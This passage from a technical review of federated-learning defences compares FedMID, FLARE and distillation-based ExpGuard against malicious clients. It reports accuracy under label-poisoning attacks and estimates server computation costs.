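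An output-based defence such as FedMID could also keep a history. The server would store each client's latest distance matrices and compare them with those of the client's next model. With 100 noise inputs and 20 layers, it would store about 99,000 numbers per client, less than 1% of the number of parameters in a ResNet-18. The server would have to keep the noise inputs fixed, which would give attackers more time to learn about them. It would also need to correct the old matrices for changes in the global model since they were computed.

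### Networks of different sizes

Clients with weak devices may need a smaller network. FLARE can't compare a penultimate layer of 128 units with one of 256, because its kernel requires vectors of equal length. FedMID can compare them in principle, because 100 test inputs produce a 100 × 100 distance matrix however many units the layer has.

But the distances tend to grow with the number of units. Suppose a wider network contains four copies of each unit in a narrower one, and the next layer has weights a quarter as large. The two networks compute the same function, but the distances in the wider one are twice as large. Unless the server corrected for scale, FedMID would therefore rate clients with these two networks as very different, just as it does when a layer's outputs double.

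If the networks differ in depth, the server would also have to decide which layers correspond. Class scores are easier to compare, because every network has one score per class. But even a perfect comparison wouldn't let the server average a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50, because their parameters don't match up.

### Sharing predictions instead of parameters

Federated distillation avoids this problem by having clients share their models' predictions. Each client's model predicts class probabilities for the same public images, and the server trains its own model on the average of these predictions. *Who to Trust?* (2025) notes that clients can then use different architectures, although its theoretical analysis assumes models of the same size. The method requires a public dataset, which doesn't need labels but should cover all the classes.

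Sharing predictions instead of parameters also limits what an attacker can do, for two reasons given in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024). First, probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one of 20 clients can change the average probability of "cat" by at most 0.05, whereas parameters have no such limit. Second, malicious predictions affect the server's model only indirectly, through the labels it trains on.

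In the experiment on CINIC-10, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, ordinary federated averaging collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise as parameters. Distillation lost little accuracy even when 45% of clients sent random labels. This comparison exaggerates distillation's advantage, because random parameters do much more damage than random labels and are also much easier to filter out.

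Two better-designed attacks did more damage. In the first, all malicious clients give a probability of 1 to the class that honest clients consider least likely. Suppose honest clients on average give an image 0.7 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". If 9 of 20 clients are malicious and answer "ship", the average becomes 0.385 for "cat", 0.165 for "dog" and 0.45 for "ship", so the server learns the wrong label. In the second, malicious clients choose the class least similar to the honest clients' answer, using similarities from a pretrained model.

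The table shows the server model's accuracy (in %) on CINIC-10 with 9 of 20 clients malicious. It was 80.2% without attackers.

| Attack | Plain average | Geometric median | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 76.9 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| Least likely class | 54.6 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Least similar class | 45.9 | 71.2 | 79.2 |

Roux and colleagues propose ExpGuard, a defence that scores each client by how far its predictions on the whole public dataset deviate from those of the other clients. In every round, ExpGuard multiplies the client's weight by $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the client's score for that round. A client that scores 1 in five successive rounds keeps $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of its original weight. Persistent attackers therefore lose influence even if no single round provides conclusive evidence against them.

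Attackers can avoid standing out by copying the most harmful prediction that any honest client makes for each image. On CIFAR-100, this reduced accuracy under ExpGuard to 46.4%, compared with 62.1% for the undisguised least-similar-class attack and 66.8% without attackers. Each malicious prediction matches an honest client's, so no test of a single image can flag it. The attackers need to see all the honest clients' predictions before sending their own, which may be difficult in practice.

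With FedMID and FLARE, the server checks what local models compute but then averages their parameters. In distillation, the server learns only from clients' predictions on public images, so nothing else a client's model computes can reach the global model directly. A pixel trigger that appears in none of the public images should be hard to pass on. Attackers could still mislabel public images that contain a natural trigger, such as racing stripes on cars.

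Roux and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks on IID data. Uneven data may be a serious problem for distillation. A client that has never trained on pictures of ships must still label the ships in the public dataset, and its confident wrong answers could look much like an attack.

### Time on the server

In Han and colleagues' tests with 20 clients on CIFAR-10, a round of FedMID took 1.22 times as long as a round of federated averaging. FedMID was slower than Multi-Krum (1.06) and FLTrust (1.04) but faster than the median (1.27) and FedCPA (1.39), so an output-based defence is not necessarily slower than a parameter-based one.

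The overhead could be larger in a real system if these times include local training and the simulation trained clients one after another. If ten clients each take 10 seconds to train, the simulation needs 100 seconds, and a 22% overhead adds 22 seconds. Real clients train at the same time, so the round would take 10 seconds without FedMID and 32 seconds with it. However, the overhead could probably be reduced. FedMID's standard results are identical to those with 500 noise inputs, so Han and colleagues probably also used 500 when measuring these times. Using 100 would save time and hardly change the ASR.

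The computation FedMID needs should grow roughly in proportion to the number of clients. Running 100 noise inputs through 1,000 ResNet-18 models takes about 56 trillion multiplications. Comparing the distance matrices of all 499,500 pairs of clients takes about 49 billion subtractions, less than 0.1% as many operations.

FLARE took 3.2 seconds for 10 clients and 28.3 seconds for 50, on a desktop processor and a single graphics card. Wang and colleagues explain that one part of the time grows with the number of clients $n$ and another with its square. Fitting a formula of this kind to the two measurements gives

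$$T(n)=0.265\,n+0.0123\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

in seconds, or about a quarter of a second per client and an eightieth of a second per pair. With 10 clients, the pairs account for a sixth of the total, and with 50 clients for just over half. Extrapolated to 1,000 clients, the formula gives about 6,400 seconds, or an hour and three quarters per round. Nobody measured this, and two data points can't confirm that the formula has the right shape.

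A more efficient program could probably be much faster. Comparing two clients requires computing 280 kernel values on vectors with 128 components, or about 36,000 multiplications. A modern processor can do these in far less than an eightieth of a second, so most of the measured time is probably software overhead, which the server could reduce by comparing many pairs at once. The server could also compare each client with 50 randomly chosen others instead of all 999. Even at the measured speed, that would cut the estimate for 1,000 clients to about 15 minutes.
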